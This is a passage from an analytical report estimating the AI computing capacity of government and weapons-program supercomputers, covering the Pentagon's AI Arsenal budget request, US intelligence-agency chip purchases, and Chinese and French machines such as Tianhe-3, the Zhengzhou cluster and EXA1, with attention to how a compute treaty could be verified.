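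It's unclear whether the agency can control them for long. According to Geo News, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that such decisions belong to the government. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the same research. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. In the 1990s, the government tried to restrict the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

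The proposed rules matter for an AI treaty even if they don't preserve the NSA's advantage. A clearance requirement would make some research inside AI companies secret, and that research would run on the companies' own chips. Commercial data centers that inspectors had expected to be able to check could then contain classified work.

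## The Pentagon and spy-agency plan to buy their own AI supercomputers

In April 2026 the Pentagon, officially the Department of War, asked Congress for $46 billion to build AI data centers and buy chips for them. The largest part, $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal program, could buy the equivalent of roughly 340,000 to 940,000 H100 chips, or 7 to 20 times the known classified capacity of the nuclear-weapons laboratories. The White House also backed a secret $9 billion request for the intelligence agencies. By late November, Congress had not approved the Pentagon's request and seemed unlikely to approve most of it.

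### How the $46 billion adds up

Press reports have put the Pentagon's plan at $46 billion, almost $30 billion and $4.2 billion. All three figures are correct, but they cover different parts of one request, which the Pentagon calls Sovereign AI Infrastructure. An attachment to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the request into three lines. Two belong to the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's networks.

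| Budget line | Who would spend it | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | Office of the Secretary | $29.5 billion | New secure data centers, with AI chips and supercomputers |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, procurement | DISA | $4.2 billion | Equipment to support AI systems |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, operations | DISA | $12.3 billion | Upgrades to facilities |

Some press coverage is hard to match to the budget lines. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes only the smallest line and notes that its source budget document does not specify which agency would manage the money, but the attachment assigns it to DISA. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the AI Arsenal money would also set up a National Security Investment Fund, but the Pentagon lists that fund separately, at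 $1 billion.

The Pentagon requested another $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for projects to speed up its adoption of AI. Either sum could pay for some computers, but there is no basis for estimating how many.

### What the Pentagon would buy

AI Arsenal would pay for both buildings and chips. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026) describe hardened data centers at multiple sites, all accredited as SCIFs, and an "initial fleet" of GPUs and AI supercomputers for them. The Pentagon intends to build all the data centers at the same time.

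The Pentagon left the budget form's columns for quantity and unit cost blank. It also did not name any sites, describe their power supply, or say how much of the money was for construction and how much for hardware. The sum is about 14 times what the same account had for all purposes in fiscal 2026.

The mandatory budget overview describes the planned system in more detail. Regional computing centers, in the United States and abroad, would support what the Department of War calls a "strategic training core". Other computers would sit beside the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in each part of the world. Troops in the field would get small computing systems in containers. The government would not own every computer in this "sovereign" system, because the plan also includes investment in some that contractors would own and operate.

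DISA's money would mostly go toward preparing facilities for AI chips. Federal Budget IQ's *DISA’s Expanding Budget* quotes the agency as wanting to fill "critical infrastructure capability gaps" and lists SCIF upgrades among the uses. VOI's *Pentagon Submits Rp797 Trillion Budget to Build Centralized AI Ecosystem* gives a more detailed list, including physical hardening, advanced cooling, modular data centers, power equipment for server racks, cabling and encryption devices. VOI, an Indonesian outlet, took its report from Russian state media, but the list fits the agency's own description. None of these items is an AI chip, although a modular data center could come with chips installed.

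### The intelligence agencies' $9 billion

The intelligence agencies want newer chips because they can't run some of the latest commercial models on their classified networks. A May 2026 New York Times article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, reported that a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchips was keeping the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on those networks. Each superchip combines two GPUs with an ordinary processor and needs liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for suitable data centers.

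The $9 billion would pay for chips and for facilities that can power and cool them. Congress had not yet approved it, but the administration was redirecting $800 million from existing funds to get some computing capacity sooner.

Companies may end up running many of the chips the agencies want to acquire. The agencies mainly use Amazon Web Services for their classified AI models, and the officials who spoke to the Times expected Amazon and other cloud providers to build the new data centers. The officials also expected a significant delay even if the money came immediately, because companies can't quickly convert an ordinary data center to classified work.

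The $9 billion may overlap with the Pentagon's $46 billion, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department and the Pentagon describes its plan as an "interagency" investment. Adding the two requests together might therefore count some chips twice.

### Why own the chips?

The Pentagon's main argument is that buying separate GPU clusters as needs arise is "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable", and that a single large buyer would get better prices and avoid redundant purchases. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support AI across the whole federal government, not only the military.

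El Capitan cost less than 40% as much per H100e as xAI's Colossus, which lends some support to the claim about prices. But the Energy Department ordered El Capitan years before the current chip shortage, and a buyer who needs hundreds of thousands of chips quickly may not get as low a price.

The other argument for the plan is control. Federal Budget IQ quotes DISA's aim to "build and control" an AI system that the government owns and operates. Defence Blog says this is appealing because commercial clouds may have security weaknesses or suppliers that the Pentagon can't fully check. The Pentagon would still depend on AI companies for models, however. More chips would not have settled its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, which was about the terms on which the military could use a model.

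### Cost, duplication and obsolescence

The plan is easy to criticize for its lack of detail. Defence Blog points out that the $4.2 billion line had no earlier funding, baseline or record of delivery for Congress to judge it by. The same is true of AI Arsenal, which is seven times as large. DISA might also struggle to use the money well, because it would have to spend $16.5 billion on AI infrastructure when its ordinary budget request for the year was $6.2 billion.

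The plan could also duplicate what companies are already building. Amazon announced in 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on its government cloud services, slightly more than the Pentagon's entire request. If the government rented that capacity, Amazon would bear the cost of construction and the risk of having too many chips. But renting would save less time than it appears to, because the classified clouds were also short of modern chips in 2026 and both approaches require new secure buildings.

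An owner also bears the loss when chips go out of date. The NSA's computing center at Fort Meade took about two and a half years to build. If the price of computing kept falling by a quarter a year, chips bought at the start of a project that long would cost about twice as much as equivalent ones bought at the end. The Pentagon could avoid this by ordering the chips late in construction, but a shortage might then leave it with empty buildings.

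The Pentagon has not yet budgeted for replacing the first chips. It projects only about $1.2 billion for the account's ordinary equipment spending from 2028 to 2031, for all purposes. Some of the original $46 billion could last into those years, since Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes it as a "multi-year" investment. Otherwise the Pentagon would have to ask Congress for another large sum or let its supercomputers become outdated.

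### What Congress had approved by December 2026

The Pentagon asked for all $46 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome opposition. Money provided through reconciliation is called mandatory, while money from the annual spending bills is called discretionary. The Pentagon's $1.45 trillion request for fiscal 2027 included $350 billion in mandatory money. The Pentagon requested no discretionary money for AI Arsenal, so the program would get nothing if Congress approved only the discretionary request, even in full.

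According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the second year in a row that the administration had assumed a reconciliation bill would provide extra defense money. The first attempt succeeded. *What You Need to Know about Pentagon and Military-Related Spending* (Gledhill 2025) found that the 2025 law provided $156 billion for national defense, and called it unusual for a reconciliation bill to contain substantial military funding. The Stimson Center, which helped publish that analysis, objects that the process involves less deliberation and transparency than regular appropriations. That objection is especially strong for AI Arsenal because the Pentagon has disclosed so little about it.

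The second attempt stalled in the spring of 2026, when Republicans in Congress planned a reconciliation bill for immigration enforcement instead. That pushed the defense request "indefinitely down the road" (Breaking Defense, *Here's what's at risk if the Pentagon's $350B reconciliation gambit fails*, 2026). In July the House passed its regular Pentagon spending bill and a blueprint for another reconciliation bill, meant partly to pay for the war with Iran (McDaniel, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*, 2026). The blueprint had room for only $60 billion in defense money, and the Senate did not vote on one before the November elections (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, 2026).

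Democrats won control of Congress starting in January 2027, so the administration had only a few weeks to pass the bill with Republican votes. In November, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed for the full $350 billion. But *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported that some Pentagon officials were already working with Congress on a smaller budget. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size was "not going to happen".

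The money could also come through the Senate's regular spending bill. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported on November 19 that the bill included nearly $69 billion of the funding the White House had wanted from reconciliation. Senators gave priority to missile defense, drones and munitions. Some of the $69 billion could be for AI computing, but it could not cover the whole AI request without displacing most of those priorities.

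The Pentagon could not sign contracts with money Congress had not provided, so any early AI Arsenal work would have needed other funds. The Department of War's *DISA awards $931 million other transaction agreement for data center modernization* (2025) announced a related deal with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, five months before the AI request, to modernize DISA's data centers and expand its own cloud service. If spent entirely on AI hardware, the $931 million would buy about 27,000 H100e at 2025 prices, but a general-purpose cloud probably needs far fewer.

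The intelligence agencies' spending is harder to track. The $800 million came from existing funds, so it is the part of these plans most likely to have been spent on chips by December. The government does not have to announce such purchases, and outsiders may never learn whether Congress approved the $9 billion.

### How many chips the money could buy

If the Pentagon spent the full $29.5 billion on hardware at Colossus's 2025 price of $35,000 per H100e, it would get about 840,000 H100e. But part of the money has to pay for buildings, and prices have probably changed since then.

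Amazon's New Carlisle data center is a guide to how the cost might divide. It cost about $50,000 per H100e, including the buildings. If the hardware cost $22,000 to $35,000 per H100e, it made up 44% to 70% of the total. Hardened buildings with SCIF accreditation should cost more than ordinary ones, so 40% is a reasonable low estimate of the hardware share and 70% is a generous high one.

The low case below combines the 40% share with the 2025 price of $35,000. The high case combines the 70% share with $22,000, the price projected for the end of 2026. The middle case uses New Carlisle's full cost per H100e.

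| Request | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal, $29.5 billion | 337,000 H100e | 590,000 | 939,000 |
| Intelligence agencies, $9 billion | 103,000 H100e | 180,000 | 286,000 |
| Intelligence agencies, $800 million already being redirected | 9,000 H100e | 16,000 | 25,000 |

These are estimates of what full funding would buy, not forecasts. The table excludes DISA's $16.5 billion because most of it seems to be for facilities. If that money paid for enough of the power and cooling that all of AI Arsenal's money could go to chips, the high case would rise to about 1.3 million H100e. The estimates would be lower if a shortage pushed prices above $35,000 or if the intelligence agencies spent much of their money on cloud services rather than hardware.

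The weapons laboratories have about 47,000 H100e on classified networks, and the NSA may have another 10,000 to 48,000, for a total of at most about 95,000. Even in the low case, AI Arsenal alone would add at least three and a half times that much. In the same case, the intelligence agencies' $9 billion would add roughly another 95,000. The redirected $800 million would buy less capacity than El Capitan has in every case.

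The program is large but not extraordinary by commercial standards. The New Carlisle site has about 700,000 H100e, more than AI Arsenal would buy in the middle case. If the new data centers did not open until 2029, the leading companies would probably be much further ahead by then. AI Arsenal would make the government a major owner of AI computing again, but it would not restore the lead government machines had in 2019.

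A fleet of this size would be hard to hide. At the efficiency projected for the QTS data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, AI Arsenal's computers would need about 300 megawatts in the low case and 820 in the high case. The NSA's two big centers have a combined 125 megawatts. Even if the Pentagon split the low-case computers equally among ten sites, each site would draw about 30 megawatts, three times the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data center.

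### Would the computers train models or only run them?

The Pentagon has published almost nothing about AI training. The clearest reference is to a "strategic training core", which almost certainly means training AI models rather than troops, because the term appears in a passage about computing centers. The Pentagon does not explain whether the core would train new models from scratch or adapt existing ones to classified data, which usually takes far less computing. The budget justification for AI Arsenal mentions only "AI compute requirements", which could mean either.

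The intelligence agencies' request appears to be mainly for running models. The officials who described it to the Times talked about testing commercial systems and deploying them for tasks such as searching for overlooked intercepts. Nobody in the article mentioned a plan to train a frontier model.

A treaty partner would still have reason to worry about the hardware, because the same GPUs can do both jobs. The number of GPUs the Pentagon connects at one site matters most. A training core with a quarter of the chips in the low case would have about 84,000 H100e, nearly twice El Capitan's capacity. At 35% utilization, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 40 days. In six months it could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost as much as xAI used for Grok 4.

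The regional and battlefield computers would be less useful for training. A container holding 100 H100e would need about 11 months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at 35% utilization, and the military would presumably want it for other work. Such a container would still exceed the 16-chip limit above which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring, and satellites are least likely to identify facilities of about that size. The Pentagon also wants some of its regional centers outside the United States, where inspectors might need the host country's permission as well as the US government's.

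## China's defense-university and weapons-program supercomputers

China's armed forces design supercomputers, but outsiders have not identified a classified Chinese machine comparable to El Capitan. Tianhe-3, the largest known system designed by a military university, has a capacity of only about 1,800 to 5,200 H100e. A newer civilian cluster in Zhengzhou has perhaps 25,000 to 49,000 H100e, and its published terms of access do not rule out military users.

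### Who builds the machines and who uses them

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. According to The Next Platform, a trade publication on high-end computing, NUDT designed and built every machine in the Tianhe line. Most of them went to national supercomputing centers, which are nominally civilian and rent time to outside customers. Tianjin Radio (天津广播) reported in *天河为京津冀人工智能奠定基石* (2026) that the Tianhe machines serve more than 10,000 institutions and companies.

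The China Academy of Engineering Physics, in Mianyang, Sichuan, designs the country's nuclear warheads. China last tested one in 1996, so the academy has the same reason to simulate weapons as Livermore and Los Alamos. Unlike Livermore, it does not publish a list of its computers, but its scientists are prominent in civilian computing. Mo Zeyao, an academy researcher, chaired China's national conference on high-performance computing in 2025. The Huanqiu (环球网) article *专家:高性能计算正在迈入智算融合“深水区* quotes Mo's opening speech, which called for connecting "islands" of computing across the country and sharing machines, data and models.

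### The US Entity List

The US Commerce Department has used its Entity List against Chinese supercomputing at least four times. Foreign organizations on the list need a license to receive American technology.

| Year | Organizations added | Reason the department gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | China Academy of Engineering Physics | Risk of contributing to weapons of mass destruction |
| 2015 | NUDT; the supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | NUDT built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with US chips, and the department believed that nuclear-weapons work used them |
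| 2019 | Sugon, a supercomputer maker; the chip designer Hygon and two related firms; an institute in Wuxi | Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and an army research institute owned the one in Wuxi |
| 2021 | The chip designer Phytium and two others; the centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | Building supercomputers for military users, military modernization or weapons of mass destruction |

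These findings are weaker evidence than they look because the department needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organization threatens US interests. It did not publish the intelligence behind its 2015 claim about nuclear work or estimate how much machine time the weapons program used. The case against Sugon is firmer because it rests on the company's own statements. China's foreign ministry has repeatedly rejected such listings, arguing that Washington defines national security too broadly in order to hold back Chinese technology.

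US export restrictions changed how NUDT builds computers. Tianhe-1A, from 2010, used Nvidia graphics processors, and Tianhe-2, from 2013, used Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators. When the United States blocked further Xeon Phi exports, the university designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and used it to upgrade Tianhe-2. Tianhe-3 uses an NUDT processor throughout.

### Tianhe-3 and its processor

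That processor, the MT-3000, has 16 general-purpose cores, 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores. The general-purpose cores run the operating system and distribute work. The accelerator cores, which do most of the arithmetic, are based on chips for processing signals such as radar and radio. They are split into four groups, each with its own memory.

NUDT has not published the size of the full Tianhe-3, so the best figures come from scientists who have used it. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four Chinese supercomputers, including Tianhe-3, to simulate how steel ages in nuclear reactors. Their paper, *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, describes Tianhe-3 as having more than 110,000 nodes, each with one MT-3000 chip, and a double-precision peak of 1.6 exaflops. But it also lists each chip at up to 11.5 trillion operations per second, and 110,000 chips at that speed would reach only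 1.27 exaflops.

The Next Platform offers a partial explanation, which is that the chip achieved a nearly identical figure, 11.6 trillion, on the TOP500 test. It calculates a true peak of about 12.9 trillion. At that speed, 1.6 exaflops would take about 124,000 chips. The same article also estimates 160,000 chips in 625 cabinets, based on a rumored peak of 2.05 exaflops. A range of 110,000 to 160,000 chips covers all of these estimates, though the upper end depends on that rumor.

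Sources also disagree about where Tianhe-3 is. The Next Platform placed it in Guangzhou and equated it with Tianhe Xingyi, announced there in December 2023. Lockwood (2026), in *Tianhe-3*, does the same, but adds "or Shenzhen?" and lists the number of processors as unknown. Some of The Next Platform's readers objected that Xingyi was a smaller, separate machine. They were probably right, because The Next Platform had earlier reported that Xingyi was only twice as fast as Tianhe-2, which would put it far short of exascale. GMT8 Press' *Tianjin releases Ultra-Intelligence Number Three Hundred Billion Trillion-Level Fusion Device Platform* (2026) also describes Tianhe-3 as belonging to the Tianjin center.

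That article is a clumsy machine translation. Its "hundred billion billion" is almost certainly a literal translation of the Chinese expression for 10¹⁸, so the center seems to have connected Tianhe-3 to an AI system of about one exaflop and a storage system of about one exabyte. One exaflop in 16-bit arithmetic would match about 1,000 H100s.

### What Tianhe-3 could train

*Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lists the MT-3000's peak speed as 32.4 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It lists no 8-bit speed, so Tianhe-3 has between 1,800 and 2,600 H100e by the standard definition. A comparison with the H100's 16-bit speed, which is fairer for training, gives 3,600 to 5,200. Even the highest figure is about an eighth of El Capitan's capacity, although the two machines are roughly comparable at physics simulation.

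Tianhe-3 also shows that estimating computing capacity from electricity supply can overstate it. The Next Platform guesses that each chip draws 300 watts with its memory, so 160,000 chips would need about 48 MW. At the usual 130 MW per 100,000 H100e, that supply would suggest 37,000 H100e, at least seven times the true number.

Lu and colleagues at Beihang University in Beijing wrote software to run Meta's Llama 2 models on the MT-3000. For a given amount of computing power, the MT-3000 has about 40% less memory bandwidth than Nvidia's A800, a chip made for the Chinese market, so data reaches its arithmetic units slowly. To compensate, the team wrote the core routines by hand and kept data on the chip for as long as possible. Matrix multiplication then ran at up to 70% of peak speed. Ten MT-3000s, which together roughly match one A800 in peak speed, produced text from a 7-billion-parameter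 model 67% to 84% faster than the A800 did.

The comparison somewhat favors the Chinese chip, because the A800 ran general-purpose software while the MT-3000 ran code tuned specifically for it. The experiment also ran finished models, so it provides little evidence about training across 100,000 chips. Lu and colleagues note that most applications on the platform are still traditional scientific programs and that AI programs tend to leave much of the hardware idle.

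The New Sunway supercomputer in Wuxi, which has a similar number of home-grown chips, is a better guide to training. In 2022 a team led by Tsinghua University reported training a model with 14.5 trillion parameters on it at just over one exaflop. Han and colleagues give New Sunway's double-precision peak as 1.5 exaflops. If its 16-bit peak is four times as high, as on LineShine, the team used about a sixth of that peak.

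| Training run | Training compute | Tianhe-3 at 35% utilization | Tianhe-3 at one-sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 21–31 days | 44–64 days |
| Threshold proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 64–93 days | 134–195 days |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.7–2.5 years | 3.7–5.3 years |

Training an AI model on Tianhe-3 could violate the stricter proposed treaties, but the machine has too little compute to matter for frontier AI. Its owners would also have to turn away other users for months. By comparison, the reactor-steel simulation used at most 8,192 nodes, about 7% of the machine.

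### Why the TOP500 missed it

Chinese operators kept their best machines out of the TOP500 for several years, until 2026. Tech Wire Asia (2026) says the absence lasted three years and coincided with tighter US controls on advanced chips. TechSpot also dates the break to 2023 and attributes it to worsening relations with the United States. Operators seem to have started withholding their largest systems earlier. Tianhe-3 and New Sunway had both reportedly passed an exaflop by 2021, when the fastest machine on the list ran at less than half that speed, and neither was ever entered.

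The usual explanation is fear of sanctions. This fits the order of events, since the 2015 listing named two machines that had each ranked first. A ranking entry also discloses the processor, which invites questions about who made it and with what equipment. Chinese officials have not confirmed this motive, and military secrecy would explain the silence about Tianhe-3 just as well.

LineShine's entry in June 2026 supports the sanctions theory, because its builders say its processors, memory and network are all Chinese, which leaves Washington less to cut off. Its chief designer, Lu Yutong, told the state news agency Xinhua that the result was proof China could innovate across the whole system, and that a country had to control the key technologies itself (褚 and 杜, 2026, *专访丨“超智融合”架构创新推动中国超算再“登顶*).

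China remained secretive about its other large supercomputers after LineShine was listed. TOP500 (2026) states in its notes on the November 2026 list that no other big system from China was reported. A verifier who treated the list as an inventory of China's government computers would miss Tianhe-3, New Sunway and a much larger AI cluster.

### The 100,000-card cluster in Zhengzhou

The National Supercomputing Internet is a network that lets customers rent time on computers across China. Its central site, or "core node", is in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (Ma, 2026) reports that the network was built under the guidance of the Ministry of Science and Technology and is open to university researchers, institutes and small companies.

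The node had 30,000 AI accelerator cards when trial operations began in February 2026 and 60,000 by April, according to The Star's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months*. It had more than 100,000 in July, according to Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026). Sugon, which Washington listed in 2019, built the cluster and calls it Sugon 8000. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026), in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily, names Hygon, listed on the same day as Sugon, as one of the cluster's chip suppliers.

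Sugon has not published the cluster's total speed. Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* reports that a block of 10,240 cards delivers more than 5 exaflops, and 快科技's *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线* (2026) says the Zhengzhou node is built from blocks of this type. At 5 exaflops per block, each card performs about 490 trillion operations per second, and 100,000 cards would deliver about 49 exaflops.

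Pandaily does not give the numerical precision of its figure. The node is equivalent to about 49,000 H100s, slightly more than El Capitan, if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or about 25,000 if it is for 8-bit. Either number could be halved if the figure is a sparse speed, which chipmakers often quote. The node may also contain slower cards, since its design allows for several brands.

| System | Processors | H100e | Main uncertainty |
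|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon 8000, Zhengzhou | about 100,000 Sugon cards | 25,000–49,000 | Precision of the published speed |
| LineShine, Shenzhen | LX2 | 11,100–20,300 | Whether its 8-bit mode is useful for training |
| New Sunway, Wuxi | 107,520 SW26010 Pro | 3,000–6,100 | 16-bit speed assumed |
| Tianhe-3, probably Tianjin | 110,000–160,000 MT-3000 | 1,800–5,200 | Number of chips |
| ORISE | 28,344 Hygon accelerators | 400–800 | 16-bit speed assumed |

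These five systems add up to 41,000 to 82,000 H100e, more than half of it from Zhengzhou. The classified networks of the US weapons laboratories have about 47,000 H100e, but none of the five Chinese systems is known to be classified.

At 35% utilization, the Zhengzhou cluster could in theory perform a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 68 to 136 days, enough to be relevant to frontier training, but it may not be able to do so yet. Sugon's Li Bin told the China Securities Journal (中国证券报, 2026) that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. He said that engineering problems remained and that adding cards did little to improve a model's performance. The largest completed training runs he described were at the 10,000-card level. At that scale, the machine could perform roughly 1.3 to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, several times less than the leading models of 2026 needed.

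Li's admission is more credible than most of the publicity about the cluster because it runs against the company's interest. But the limit is in software and networking, so engineers can fix it without adding chips. Sugon has also begun work on a second 100,000-card system with a Beijing research institute.

### What the armed forces buy

Purchasing notices are the main public evidence about the AI hardware that China's armed forces own, and the quantities in them are tiny. In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined 24 public contracts that military units and state defense companies had awarded in 2020. It could identify 97 individual AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies.

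In January 2024, after the United States had banned exports of Nvidia's best chips to China, Reuters reported on its review of more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state bodies had obtained Nvidia's A100. One army unit in Wuxi had asked for three A100s and, later, a single H100. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the weapons academy had bought American chips through resellers at least a dozen times in two and a half years, despite having been on the Entity List since 1997. Many went to a laboratory that studies fluid dynamics, a field that includes modeling nuclear explosions. The academy bought ordinary commercial processors from Intel and Nvidia, which suggests they were for workstations and small clusters.

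None of these samples can measure total capacity. The armed forces publish only unclassified tenders, which would presumably omit a secret data center, and a university or contractor can buy chips on a unit's behalf. The notices show that military bodies wanted Nvidia hardware and could get some of it, but not whether the armed forces also own thousands of chips. Smuggled chips would add an unknown amount to the total.

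In CSET's later and much larger sample, China's armed forces spread 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 across more than 1,500 organizations, including many private companies and civilian universities. The awards cover all kinds of AI products and services, so their number doesn't measure computing power.

More recent tenders point to Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models, while only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. After studying several hundred tenders, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, told Reuters that contractors increasingly claimed to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. These claims are hard to check, and contractors have an obvious motive to make them. Patent filings by researchers at defense universities still referred to Nvidia's A100.

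DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so a military unit can copy a model onto its own network and run it on a server or two. Adapting a model takes little more hardware. In 2024, researchers at institutions including the army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model they had further trained on 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record contained 1,000 tokens, one pass through the data would have taken about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about six hours on a single H100. Free access to good models helps explain why the visible purchases are so small.

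In January 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of a military complex of about 1,500 acres under construction southwest of Beijing, which US officials believed would be a wartime command center. A headquarters of that size would need a great deal of computing, but the images are not enough to estimate how much. Public sources do not appear to identify any Chinese military data center with a known power supply or chip count, as they do for the NSA's sites in Utah and Maryland.

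### Civilian machines and military users

In the United States, the main classified supercomputers have known owners and sit on secured sites, so a treaty could at least begin with a list of weapons laboratories. That list would not cover every machine with links to weapons work, since the American equivalents of Zhengzhou, such as the supercomputers at Argonne, have such links through the Genesis Mission. A similar list for China would leave out most of the computers that its weapons designers might use. Under the policy of "military-civil fusion", which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, the Chinese government encourages the military, companies and universities to share technology and facilities.

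China's military and civilian supercomputing programs also overlap in people and technology. Lu Yutong worked on Tianhe-2 at NUDT before leading the civilian center in Shenzhen. LineShine's operating system is called Kylin, a name first used for a system developed at NUDT. Beihang University, where Lu Yao and colleagues adapted Llama to the Tianhe processor, has been on the Entity List since 2001 for its role in missile and aerospace research. Any of these links could be innocent, and American supercomputing has many like them. Together they mean an outsider can't infer who uses a Chinese machine from who built it.

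Chinese officials and state media describe the national centers as civilian, a label that includes police work. Shang Jiandong, who directs Zhengzhou's older supercomputing center, told the Henan Daily that supercomputing should not happen behind closed doors and that the center's job was to bring it to fields and factory floors. The newspaper's report, *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？* (师 and 郭, 2026), lists a geological model for finding minerals, air-quality forecasts, and a system that analyzes more than 10,000 video streams at once for urban security.

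The openness is partly real. Henan Daily reporters toured the 100,000-card hall and described its cooling system, in which the servers sit in a coolant that boils at 50 °C and water from a nearby lake carries off the heat. No journalist has had such a tour of the NSA's computer halls. But the list of showcase projects need not include every job. Wang and Ma (2026), in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications*, report that the cluster will serve research institutions, universities, companies and individuals. Those categories could include NUDT, which is a university, and the weapons academy, which is a research institution. No public evidence shows that either has used the node, and no published rule appears to forbid it.

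China's secrecy law restricts connecting computers that hold state secrets to public networks, so weapons codes and intercepted messages should stay off a cluster that anyone can rent. But a military user could train a language model in two stages. The first stage, training a general model on public text, takes nearly all of the computing and could be done in Zhengzhou, where it would look like ordinary civilian work. The user could then copy the model to a small secret cluster and adapt it there to classified data. Neither stage would require a large secret building.

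Under a treaty, China could declare the Zhengzhou node with little embarrassment, since it has already advertised it, but declaring how the node is used would be much harder. The network has more than 1.4 million registered users and about 250,000 accelerator cards, according to the Henan Daily. A customer who rented 1,000 of the cards in Zhengzhou, 1% of the node, could perform between 1.3 and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. That would exceed the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and inspectors would have to distinguish that customer's computation from all the other users' work.

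## Nuclear-weapons-program supercomputers in France, Britain, Russia and India

France, Britain, Russia and India also simulate nuclear weapons instead of testing them, but on much smaller computers than El Capitan. Only France is known to have a weapons-program machine with thousands of AI chips. That machine, EXA1-HE, is equivalent to about 2,700 H100s, a sixteenth of El Capitan's capacity. France also has a separate military AI supercomputer, Asgard, whose size is secret. The known British, Russian and Indian machines are probably each equivalent to a few dozen H100s at most. None of the four countries is known to have a classified computer that could train a model near the 2026 frontier within six months.

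### France's simulation machines

The military applications division of France's atomic energy commission (CEA) designs the country's warheads and has its computers at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. A history by CEA describes four generations of machines, from Tera1 to Tera1000, each tied to the needs of a particular weapons program. Together they increased the designers' computing power 500,000-fold in about 20 years. The division began designing computers jointly with a manufacturer so that nobody could cut off its supply. That manufacturer has sold machines under the names Bull, Atos and Eviden, and is now called Bull again.

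The current system, EXA1, has two parts. The first, EXA1-HF, entered service at the end of 2021 and has only general-purpose processors, 12,960 AMD chips according to Atos (2021). CEA's *EXA* gives a double-precision peak of 36 petaflops and a power consumption of 6 MW, while Scientific Computing World's *CEA launches its new EXA1 supercomputer* reports 4.96 MW. The processors have no special units for AI. They would run about twice as fast in 32-bit arithmetic as in double precision, so EXA1-HF could do roughly the work of 70 H100s.

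The second part, EXA1-HE, uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. insideHPC (2024) reported that EXA1-HE had 477 nodes and a peak of 104 petaflops. By October 2025 it had grown to 672 nodes and 180 petaflops, according to the commission's slides, *CEA Supercomputing Complex Site Update* (Wiber, 2025).

Wiber does not give the number of superchips per node, but it is almost certainly four. Slides from CALMIP, a computing center in Toulouse, show four per node in Kairos, a civilian Bull machine with the same type of chip. Four per node would give EXA1-HE 2,688 superchips. Each can reach 67 trillion double-precision operations per second with its matrix units, for a total of 180 petaflops.

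TOP500 (2026) lists Kairos at 46 kilowatts for its 64 superchips. At that rate, EXA1-HE would draw about 1.9 megawatts, excluding cooling. It has almost 40 times the AI capacity of EXA1-HF but would use about a third of the electricity. It was bought mainly for simulation, but Jacques-Charles Lafoucriere, a program director in the military division, said in Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program* that it would also meet the division's AI needs.

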